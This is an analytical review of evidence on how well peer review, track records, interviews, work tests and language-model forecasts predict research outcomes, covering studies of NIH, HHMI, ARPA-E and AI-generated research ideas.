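Choosing by lone support was practically equivalent to a lottery by Wang's criterion, a difference of less than 5 points in either direction. Wang set that margin after seeing preliminary results. With half as many extra places, the estimate was too imprecise to meet the criterion.

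The 7.75-point gap probably overstates what a funder would lose by using real tickets. The lone-support rule is designed to remove whatever the average score can predict. A reviewer with a real ticket would probably use it on a paper they had scored very highly, and choosing papers by their best single score worked nearly as well as choosing by the average.

However, the best score seems to have worked mainly because it raises the average. Once Wang adjusted it for the average and the number of reviewers, it did no better than a lottery. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer whose score reached the level usually needed for acceptance. The papers with that reviewer were 0.17 percentile points ahead, with an interval of −2.60 to 2.76. An enthusiastic review was worth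 counting in the average, but there was no sign that it deserved extra weight.

This is good evidence against automatically choosing papers that have a lone supporter, but weaker evidence against golden tickets. About 62 per cent of the rejected papers had at least one score at the acceptance level, so reviewers with only one ticket each would have to choose among their favourites, and could use knowledge that their scores do not capture. ICLR may also have already accepted the papers whose lone supporters argued most convincingly, leaving weaker cases among the rejected papers.

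Unlike the lone supporter of a conference paper, a reviewer who alone supports a research proposal is also predicting how work that nobody has done will turn out. The test does not show whether such predictions are better or worse informed.

The 30 per cent of papers whose citations Wang could not trace were mostly recent. Coverage was at least 96 per cent up to 2021 but only 55 to 61 per cent in later years. Average score still did much better than lone support under three assumptions about the missing papers, but none covered the case where those papers included most of the lone supporters' successes. Wang also measured the average outcome, whereas funders want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs. A rule could find more breakthroughs than a lottery even if its average outcome were no better.

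Even so, a trial of golden tickets should compare the projects they save from rejection with those next in line for funding by average score. Comparing them only with typical rejected projects would make the tickets look good even if the projects they saved were no better than those next in line.

### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

According to Wang's summary, a review by Guthrie and colleagues found that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review was a bias against innovative work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran one of the best-known experiments on this question, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a medical school that offered prizes for research ideas about endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who scored each proposal's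 likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it.

A professional librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers used the keywords to measure how close a proposal was to each reviewer's publications. They measured novelty as the share of the proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical articles.

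Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest reviewers scored about one point lower than the most distant ones, a large effect when scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the proposals' quality cannot explain the gap. This result is compatible with Franzoni and colleagues' finding that experts at the Novo Nordisk Foundation were too generous. Franzoni and colleagues compared scores with later citations, while Boudreau and colleagues compared reviewers with one another, so experts could score lower than outsiders and still be too optimistic.

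With full controls, the most novel proposals also scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised the score.

This result is much less secure than the one about expertise, because the researchers could not assign novelty at random. Without controls, the drop was only 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large estimate comes from a model with many controls for topic, author and format, fitted to 689 reviews, which at about 14 per proposal cover only around 50 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls reveal a penalty that other differences between proposals had hidden. But they did not track how the projects turned out, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals might have had worse prospects.

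Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, studied risk more directly by asking 605 experienced reviewers to score two invented summaries of NIH applications. One had no weaknesses, and the other described equally important and innovative research with moderate risks in the approach, the lead scientist or both. The risks predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did. Reviewers' own tolerance for risk, estimated with a personality questionnaire, made no difference.

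Lower scores were reasonable here, because the risks made the project less likely to succeed without making success more valuable. The experiment shows that reviewers penalise risk. To find out whether they penalise it too much, researchers need to know what risky projects go on to produce.

### Risky grants at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of R01 and similar NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They had no access to rejected applications, so they studied which funded grants were renewed (about 45 per cent). They used four measures to infer how risky each grant was from the papers it had already produced.

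| Measure of risk | What it captures | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the grant's work but not the earlier work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
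| Standing out | Combinations of topics absent from other grants in the same area | 4.0 points lower |

These figures account for the investigator's age, past citations and funding, among other things. More novel grants were renewed more often, by about as much as risky ones were renewed less often.

This result seems to contradict that of Boudreau and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies define novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted keyword pairs that had first appeared in the previous three years, which would include topics that had just become fashionable. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs that nobody had ever published, and found that reviewers mainly penalised the proposals with the most such pairs. Reviewers may like ideas that are new but recognisable, and distrust those with no precedent.

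The renewal study cannot establish that risk caused the lower rates. It has no direct measure of how risky the renewal proposals were, and some investigators never applied for renewal. A wide gap between a grant's best and worst papers could mean that the investigator took risks, or just that some papers were poor. Azoulay and Greenblatt also left out grants that produced no papers, which must include many of the risky projects that failed completely.

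They offer two reasons to think the penalty is excessive. First, on most measures the penalty was larger for new investigators, whose prospects are harder to judge and who might therefore deserve more latitude. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. If reviewers demand more of risky projects, the few that pass should do better than the rest.

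The patent evidence is suggestive, but it compares averages. A few big successes could raise the average for risky grants even if those that barely won renewal were no better than safe grants that also barely won it. For extreme outcomes, the pattern also reversed when Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for how productive the grant had already been.

An earlier study by Azoulay and others compared NIH grantees with scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that tolerates early failure and supports people over a long period. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH grantees. The institute's advantage might come from how it treats projects after selection. If so, changing how panels score proposals would not reproduce it.

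### Choosing proposals that divide reviewers

If risky proposals divide reviewers, a funder could find them by looking for disagreement. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested whether scientists would want funders to do this. In the study, 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants saw the titles of real projects, with abstracts available, and 30 invented review scores for each project. They ranked the projects, four at a time, by how much they wanted to fund them.

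The experts mainly wanted projects with high average scores. Raising a project's average by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, from a baseline of 33 per cent. Among projects with the same average, they preferred those that divided reviewers. Raising the variance of a project's scores by one standard deviation made them 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. This preference was stronger for projects close to their own research, which suggests that experts can score harshly and still want to back a disputed idea.

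Tight budgets weakened the preference. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one, and they tended to drop one that had divided reviewers. Applying the first group's preferences to several sets of review scores changed about 5 per cent of funding decisions on average, or 10 per cent when using only the preferences of the group's members with the most relevant expertise.

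Carson and colleagues measured scientists' choices and had no evidence on whether the disputed projects would do better. Only about 9 per cent of the scientists they contacted took part, and those who like risk may have been more likely to respond. According to Wang, Barnett and colleagues (2018) found no link between reviewer disagreement and later citations among the 227 projects at the unnamed biomedical funder described earlier. That sample left out most proposals with one enthusiast and several sceptics, because they were unlikely to win funding. Disagreement is also a poor sign of novelty. In a study of 49 journals that Wang cites, reviewers disagreed about as much over more novel papers as over less novel ones.

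The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency, has funded disputed proposals for years. It asks outside experts to score proposals for energy technology but lets a programme director decide which to recommend. Directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have less reason than career officials to build a record of safe choices. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) analyses 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 per cent.

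A funded project counted as "promoted" if it would have lost under a strict ranking. If a director funded nine proposals in a programme, for example, any funded project outside the nine with the best average scores was promoted. About 55 per cent of completed projects were promoted. The share would have been roughly 69 per cent if the directors had ignored the scores entirely, so they gave the scores some weight but often overruled them.

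Directors tended to side with the most enthusiastic reviewers. On a five-point scale, each extra point in a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points. The lowest score made almost no difference once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the highest. Directors also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers described as "creative".

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on short-term measures, including papers, patent applications and private investment. But with only 165 completed projects, the study had about a 50% chance of missing even a 15-percentage-point gap in the share of projects that published a paper. The directors also managed the projects after choosing them, so good management may have helped the weaker ones.

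Ideally, the study would have compared the promoted projects with the higher-scoring proposals they displaced, but ARPA-E did not fund those proposals. The promoted projects could match the other funded projects because the directors spotted merit that reviewers had missed, even if scores were useful in general, or because the scores were uninformative. The study therefore suggests that an expert can overrule reviewers without obvious harm, but it does not show that doing so improves results.

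Officials don't necessarily use such freedom when they have it. NSF once let its staff spend up to 5 per cent of funds on exploratory grants without normal peer review. According to the Good Science Project, a newsletter promoting science funding reform, these grants used only about 0.6 per cent of the agency's operating budget, even though an evaluation found the programme highly successful.

### How scores can predict top papers and still penalise risk

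In Li and Agha's study, NIH scores predicted the most-cited papers better than ordinary ones, which may seem at odds with the idea that panels penalise risk. Park and colleagues concluded from the stimulus grants that NIH is not especially averse to risk, because its regular projects had more varied results and more top papers than the stimulus-funded ones.

Highly cited papers don't always come from risky projects, though. Many come from strong groups working on questions the field already considers important, and reviewers may be good at recognising such work. Both studies also cover only projects that NIH eventually funded, so they can't be used to estimate how many potential breakthroughs NIH rejected.

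Scores can also predict breakthroughs while being unfair to risky projects. Suppose a panel reviews 100 conventional and 100 risky proposals. In each group, 50 are strong, with a 10 per cent chance of producing a top paper, and 50 are weak, with a 2 per cent chance. The panel gives high scores to all 50 strong conventional proposals but to only 20 of the 50 strong risky ones. Every other proposal gets a low score.

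The 70 high-scoring proposals would produce seven top papers on average, or 10 per cent. The 130 low-scoring ones would produce five, or just under 4 per cent. Researchers would correctly conclude that the scores predict top papers, yet the panel would have given low scores to most of the strong risky proposals. Researchers could detect this bias only by comparing proposals with the same score. Among the low-scoring proposals, 5 per cent of the risky ones would produce a top paper, compared with 2 per cent of the conventional ones.

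Nobody seems to have made that comparison on a large set of proposals whose riskiness was recorded before the work began. Li and Agha had scores and results but did not separate risky proposals from safe ones, and Azoulay and Greenblatt had measures of risk but no scores. NIH could combine scores with measures of risk, since it holds the applications, including rejected ones, and their average scores. It would still need to fund some low-scoring risky proposals to learn what they produce.

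Even that would miss the ideas that scientists never propose because they expect reviewers to reject them. In a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, which made quick awards during the pandemic, 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Azoulay and Greenblatt, who cite the survey, report that some would pursue more ambitious research programmes and hypotheses that others consider unlikely to succeed. If those answers are accurate, peer review could make science more cautious even if every panel scored the proposals it received without bias.

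## Predicting from the person: track record, interviews and work tests

A funder that doubts its ability to judge unusual projects can choose researchers instead and let them pick their own projects. It must then predict how well they will do from their track record, an interview or a sample of their work.

### What a publication record predicts

Past output usually predicts later output better than review scores do, and at the Hungarian fund the margin was wide. At NIMH, where scores had no detectable link to citations, investigators' earlier funding and publications were moderately strong predictors.

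Part of any record is luck, and the share is larger when the record is short. Suppose researchers in some field average two papers a year, their long-run rates have a standard deviation of one paper a year, and each person's papers appear at random at that person's rate. Over t years, lasting differences between people add t² to the variance of the paper counts, and luck adds 2t. The reliability of the record is the share of the variance due to lasting differences, t / (t + 2), which is 0.33 after one year, 0.71 after five and 0.83 after ten. If a researcher has published 20 papers in five years, twice the average, a funder should expect about 3.4 a year in future, not 4.

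If doctoral students average half a paper a year, with the same spread relative to the average, reliability becomes t / (t + 8), which is only 0.2 after two years. A student who published two papers in that time instead of the usual one would have an expected rate of 0.6 papers a year instead of 0.5. The papers may also reflect the supervisor's contribution more than the student's, so a publication record predicts little about a beginner, even though it works well for an established scientist.

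Some of the lasting differences have little to do with ability. A scientist with a large laboratory and steady funding will probably publish more next year, and one grant can help to win the next. Researchers can isolate the effect of reputation by looking at citations to papers written before an honour, since the honour can't have improved those papers. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes such a test on scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). Appointment had only a very modest effect on citations to their earlier papers. These scientists were already eminent, so an honour might do more for someone unknown.

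Money may matter more than reputation. In the small NSF study described earlier, only the size of the award predicted the number of papers. A funder that only wants to forecast output can use a track record whether it reflects ability or advantage. But a record built partly on other funders' money will mislead a funder that wants to find the people who would do the most with its own.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

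HHMI is the best-studied example of a funder that chooses "people, not projects". Universities nominate candidates. A jury narrows the list, mostly by visible achievements such as an influential paper published without the candidate's mentor. It then examines the remaining candidates' records and plans in depth. Investigators typically get at least two five-year terms and can change direction whenever they like.

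Azoulay and his co-authors followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no data on the runners-up, so they compared the investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, and the winners still had to compete for grants from NIH and other funders.

The two groups were not equally strong at the start, so the researchers matched them statistically. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and influential papers, and dropped 49 people who had no comparable scientist in the other group. They weighted each remaining prize winner by p / (1 − p), where p is that estimated chance, so someone with a 50 per cent chance counted in full and someone with a 10 per cent chance counted as one-ninth. Finally, they compared how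 much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any constant difference between the groups would cancel out.

By this method, appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, the number in the most-cited 5 per cent of their year by 55 per cent, and the number in the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The two groups had similar results for about three years, and the investigators did better only after four or five.

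Matching on past achievements reduced the raw gap between the groups by about a third, so the investigators' records accounted for some of their later lead. But matching could not adjust for anything else the jury saw in them. The blog Nintil points out that the best statistical model of who got appointed explains only 16 per cent of the variation. Some of the rest must be chance, but if the jury also had good reasons that don't show up in a publication list, the study's estimate of the appointment's effect includes gains that came from picking people who would have done better anyway.

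Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the jury just picked rising stars, because the investigators also had more failures. They published 35 per cent more papers that did worse, by citations, than anything they had published before their appointment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the investigators published more papers of every kind. With 39 per cent more papers overall, 35 per cent more failures would leave the failure rate about the same. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods.

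The study also can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. The investigators had very large research budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They may also have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 later winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. A funder that chose people the way HHMI does but offered smaller grants could get much weaker results.

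The prize winners' careers show how hard it is to judge newcomers. Elite juries had chosen them for exceptional promise just as they were starting their first laboratories. Yet 45 of the 393 turned out to be implausible candidates for HHMI, mostly because they had produced no influential paper since. HHMI's own jury usually had the advantage of judging people several years later, close to their tenure decisions.

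### Testing candidates directly

When a record is too short to be useful, a selector can test the person. Psychologists have studied such tests for about a century, almost always in ordinary jobs. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of results. Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates in 2022, mostly downwards.

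| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Lower in one setting in ten than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Trial period | 0.44 | – | – |
| Reference check | 0.26 | – | – |

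Each figure is an estimated correlation with overall job performance, usually measured by supervisor ratings. The last column shows how much the revised estimates vary between settings. For structured interviews, the correlation ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 per cent of settings, so a badly designed interview may predict performance less well than a good test of almost any other kind.

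In an *unstructured interview*, interviewers ask different candidates different questions and form an overall impression. In a *structured interview*, they ask everyone the same questions, usually after analysing what the job requires, and score each answer. The 1998 figures for both come from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which combined 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. Structured interviews predicted job performance better than unstructured ones, but they did not predict performance in training better, with correlations of 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones. Structuring interviews may therefore not help programmes select fellows who are still learning to do research.

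A newer analysis, *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), is less favourable to interviews. It examined how well they predict separate aspects of performance. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (2024), it found that interviews explained about 9 per cent of the variation in performance among more than 30,000 people. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, which falls between the revised figures for the two kinds of interview.

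A *work test* for a repair job might give applicants a series of faulty electric motors to fix. A *job-knowledge test* covers what they know about the work. Both suit people who have already learned the job. *Cognitive tests* measure general reasoning ability, cost little and also work for beginners. In the 1998 figures, they predicted success in training (0.56) slightly better than success on the job.

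*Reference checks* were among the weaker methods. A *trial period* did better, but it is expensive because the employer hires people with little screening and watches them for six to eight months. Schmidt and Hunter add that supervisors dislike dismissing people and tend to lower the standard instead. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the methods should not be ranked on small differences between them.

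Schmidt and Hunter found that years of experience correlated only 0.18 with performance, and years of education 0.10. But when candidates described their best relevant achievements and assessors scored those against a scale of worked examples, the correlation was 0.45. A selector who reads a CV by counting years in research, or perhaps papers, may miss most of the useful information.

### Why the estimates fell

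Both sets of estimates are raw correlations that have been corrected upwards. The first correction is for noise in the supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for these ratings, so a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25 / √0.60, or 0.32.

The second correction, for range restriction, is the disputed one. Researchers who study hiring had corrected studies of existing employees, about 80 per cent of the total, as if they were as restricted as studies of job applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction in studies of employees is usually small. They calculate that it becomes substantial only if the new test correlates above 0.70 with the employer's original selection method and the employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants.

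A rough calculation with Thorndike's formula raises the correlation of 0.32 above to 0.35 if employees' test scores have 90 per cent of the spread of applicants' scores, and to 0.43 if they have only 70 per cent.

Critics reply that the restriction was only assumed to be small. Earlier reviews found similar raw correlations in studies of employees and studies of applicants, as one would expect if both groups were about equally restricted. In the large US government data set behind the 1998 figure for cognitive tests, employees' scores also varied less than those of the working population. Employers may have caused that through their hiring, but people also choose jobs that suit them, so the applicants for any one job probably already varied less than the whole workforce.

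Sackett and his co-authors replied to a critique by Oh and colleagues in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023). They say they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but studies of employees often don't report how the employer hired them, and leaving out a small correction understates validity only modestly. Kulikowski objects in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that the lower figures depend on too many subjective decisions. Several of the critics have since continued the argument together in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

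Neither side can settle the matter without data on the original applicants, and the true figure for cognitive tests in those older studies may well lie between 0.31 and 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a lower correlation of 0.22 in studies from this century. Sackett and colleagues suggest this is because jobs now involve less manufacturing and more teamwork, which cognitive tests predict less well.

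The dispute over correcting for range restriction matters less for work tests. Schmidt and Hunter had no data to make that correction for work tests, so removing it can't explain why the figure fell from 0.54 to 0.33. Newer studies must account for most of that fall, and for most of the smaller fall for job-knowledge tests. A programme that relies on work tests should therefore plan around 0.33, whoever is right about the correction.

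Adding a second method improves prediction, though by less than the older figures implied. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that a work test and a cognitive test together would correlate 0.63 with performance. If the two tests correlate 0.38 with each other, as Schmidt and Hunter assumed, the combined correlation is about 0.39 under the revised figures, compared with 0.33 for the work test alone. Using the revised figures, Sackett and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.61 for the best-weighted combination of six methods, including a structured interview, and 0.56 without the cognitive test.

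Combining methods can also make predictions worse. Suppose a score for past achievements correlates 0.40 with later performance, an unstructured interview correlates 0.19, and the two correlate 0.40 with each other because a strong CV impresses interviewers. Giving them equal weight produces a correlation of (0.40 + 0.19) / √2.8, or 0.35, which is lower than the 0.40 from the achievement score alone.

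### Whether the figures apply to research

Most of these studies concern work very different from research. The figure of 0.51 for cognitive tests is for jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual and mid-level office work, and employers have often used work tests to hire welders, machinists and carpenters. In the 1998 data, cognitive tests predicted performance better in more complex jobs, with the figure rising from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs. This trend may not extend to research, because applicants for research posts have already passed through years of academic selection and so probably differ less in reasoning ability than applicants for most jobs.

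The outcome is different too. A supervisor's rating may cover how quickly someone works, how well they cooperate and whether they cause trouble. Sackett and colleagues note that studies often don't report which of these the rating includes. A research funder cares about these only as far as they lead to good research. A supervisor could reasonably give a low rating to a scientist who neglects the assigned project to work on a better one.

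Outcomes also vary far more in research than in professional and managerial jobs, where Schmidt and Hunter report that output has a standard deviation of 48 per cent of the average. Among the NIH grants that Li and Agha studied, the standard deviation of citations was 197 per cent of the average. Output and citations are different measures, but a method that reliably identifies competent people may still be poor at finding the few who will produce most of the influential work.

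The hiring figures are corrected for noisy ratings, which makes them look too strong in comparison with the grant studies. Without that correction, the revised estimate for structured interviews falls from 0.42 to about 0.33. The correlation of 0.09 between NIH scores and citations wasn't corrected this way, and it came only from grants in the top fifth. Interviews may well predict supervisors' ratings better than reviewers predict citations, but the gap between 0.42 and 0.09 greatly exaggerates the difference.

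Methods that sample the job's own tasks and knowledge mostly predicted better than general measures of a person, and scored answers predicted better than impressions. This broad pattern is more likely to carry over to research than the exact figures are, and there is no obvious reason why research should be an exception to it.

### Doctoral students and research fellows

Doctoral admissions offer a closer comparison, because universities can count the papers their students publish. In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) followed students who entered a biomedical programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Ratings from recommendation letter writers predicted which students would publish more first-author papers, but test scores, grades, the amount of earlier research experience and interviewers'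 ratings did not. Students who published several first-author papers had stronger ratings from their letter writers than students who published none.

Range restriction affects this study too, since the university had used the same information to choose the students. If it admitted the top tenth on some measure, a correlation of 0.30 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.13 among those admitted, and a correlation that small is easy to miss in a single programme. The null results are therefore weak evidence against using grades or tests to reject the weakest applicants, but better evidence against using them to choose between two strong ones.

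*Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, which supports testing, rejects the beliefs that ability tests are unrelated to creativity and that scores stop mattering above some threshold. Even if both beliefs are wrong on average, test scores could still be of little use in a group of applicants who nearly all score highly.

The result for letters seems to conflict with the low figure for reference checks in ordinary hiring. One explanation is that a research mentor has watched the student do research for months, so the letter is in effect a report on a trial period. The result could also be due to chance, because Hall and colleagues tested several parts of the application and found a link for only one. If the first explanation is right, a programme should give most weight to letters from people who supervised the candidate's research closely, and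 should ask them specific questions, such as how the candidate compares with other students they have supervised and what the candidate did when an experiment failed.

The finding about research experience also fits the hiring data, in which years of experience predicted little. A student who spent three summers washing glassware has more experience than one who spent a single summer working out why an assay kept failing, but has probably learned less about doing research.

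There is less evidence on interviews for research fellowships. EMBO's fellowship committees, described earlier, relied on each applicant's record as well as an interview, so the winners' later success can't show whether the interviews improved the choice.

A fellowship programme could cheaply test whether interviews improve on predictions made from written applications alone. Reviewers would score each application before the interview, and interviewers would give their own scores without seeing the reviewers'. A few years later, the programme could compare both sets of scores with how the fellows' research turned out. It would learn more if it also followed applicants who narrowly missed out. It would need several years' intake, because a link of the size seen in ordinary hiring is hard to detect among a few dozen fellows.

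### What a research work test can measure

A good work test uses the tasks that separate strong researchers from weak ones in that job. For an experimental scientist, these might include finding the flaw in a study design, analysing a messy data set and explaining in writing what an ambiguous result means. Every candidate should get the same materials and time, and the tools they would have at work.

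Graders should agree on a scoring guide before they read any answers and should not know whose answers they are reading. Otherwise the grades may partly reflect the candidate's university. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that assessment centres, which put candidates through several simulated work tasks, predict performance better when psychologists and managers assess candidates together than when either group does so alone. For research, this might mean pairing a specialist in the topic with someone experienced in assessing people.

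Several short tasks are usually better than one. If candidates' scores on two different tasks correlate 0.30, a single task has a reliability of 0.30, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of four tasks a reliability of 0.63. This raises the ceiling on the test's correlation with any outcome from 0.55 to 0.79. Adding graders to a single task would not have the same effect, because they would all be judging the same performance, which depends on whether the task suits the candidate.

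Even a well-designed test measures what people can do when they try hard for a few hours. Psychologists call this *maximum performance*, and they call the level a person keeps up over months of ordinary work *typical performance*. Research depends heavily on typical performance. A candidate who does superb work in an afternoon may lose interest in a problem that takes two years, while a slow starter may solve it.

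The most serious omission from a work test is the choice of problem, because whoever writes the test has already made it. Azoulay and colleagues describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. His success does not show that ignoring reviewers is wise, because similar gambles that failed are rarely reported. But a work test based on the first two projects could only have shown that Capecchi was a capable experimenter, which the reviewers already believed.

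Selectors can try to test this skill by asking candidates to propose a problem and defend it. Like any grant panel, the graders then have to guess whether work that nobody has done will succeed. They can rely less on that guess by scoring the candidate's reasoning, including whether the candidate knows what others have tried, can name a result that would change their mind, and has an easy way to find out early if the idea is wrong. A structured interview can cover past choices in the same way, by asking how the candidate decided to abandon a project.

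A trial period in which candidates choose their own problem comes closest to the real task, but it usually ends before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. HHMI's investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of the prize winners, so a supervisor who has to decide after six months can judge mainly how the candidate chose the problem.

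## Judging AI research ideas before the experiments are run

AI experiments are often quick and cheap enough that researchers can test even the ideas reviewers disliked, which avoids the range restriction in data on funded grants.

### Forty-three ideas carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, used ideas from their earlier study of natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research concerned with text. Experts had written some of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest. Reviewers had scored all the ideas without knowing whether an expert or the system had produced them. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors, and was meant to be feasible within three months.

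The team recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Each researcher named their preferred topics, and the team drew an idea at random from those. This gave 19 researchers a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent 103 hours on average writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a four-page paper. They could change details such as the data sets but not the proposed method. 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from either, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects on nearly the same scales.

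| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation between stages, human ideas | Correlation between stages, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

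The first effectiveness score is a forecast of how well the method would work, and the second is a judgement of how well it worked compared with established methods.

Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four scales. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the ideas that current models produce. They are better evidence about the reviewers, who clearly preferred the AI ideas even though those ideas showed no advantage when carried out.

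Within each group, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The samples are too small to show much more. With 24 ideas, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and with 19, about 0.46. For the overall scores of human ideas, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.32 to 0.57, so the first reviewers may have predicted the later scores fairly well or not at all. These correlations also leave out the difference between the two groups, which the first reviewers got wrong, so a funder choosing from all 43 ideas would have done worse than the correlations suggest.

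The novelty scores help explain why the correlations are so low. An idea's novelty hardly depends on how the experiments turn out, and the second group of reviewers judged the projects reasonably faithful to the original ideas. The two groups should therefore have given the same idea similar novelty scores, but the correlation between their scores was about zero. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers probably explains much of this, and it would weaken the other correlations too. If the average scores at each stage had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15, about what the team found for the overall scores of human ideas.

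### What the first reviewers overlooked

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject and found that reviewers of the ideas often assumed the method would work, or made their praise conditional on it. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and added that the project would be worth publishing if the experiments succeeded. Almost all the reviewers who saw results discussed them, and their scores often depended on them.

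Reviewers of the ideas could have noticed some of the other problems. Reviewers of the finished projects complained about missing comparisons with standard methods, high computing costs and methods that were unlikely to work elsewhere. Those who reviewed the ideas had almost never mentioned these points, though a careful reader can often check them in a plan. One AI idea relied on a data set that did not exist, which anyone could have discovered by searching for it.

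Six AI ideas called for people to judge the models' answers, but the researchers carrying them out switched to automatic grading to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had praised the planned analysis with native speakers as a potentially major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human checks. The first reviewer could have asked whether recruiting so many people in three months was realistic. But such changes explain little of the overall drop in scores, because scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

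The second group may also have applied a stricter standard. Human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but their overall score fell by 0.63. By then reviewers were judging the writing and analysis of a complete paper as well as its idea.

### Choosing between two published ideas

Predicting which of two ideas will do better on a particular test avoids subjective scores. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers, along with their results on at least three benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). The method that won on more benchmarks counted as better. The team fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers from before June 2024. Every test pair included at least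 one idea published after that date.

The team also asked 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each topic. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the fine-tuned model was right on 29 (64.4 per cent).

Forty-five pairs are too few for a firm comparison between the experts and the model. The standard error of a percentage near 50 is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or 7.5 points, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The experts' true accuracy could be from about a third to nearly two-thirds, and the model's from about 50 to 78 per cent. If the two were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, a gap of at least seven pairs would still arise about one time in six.

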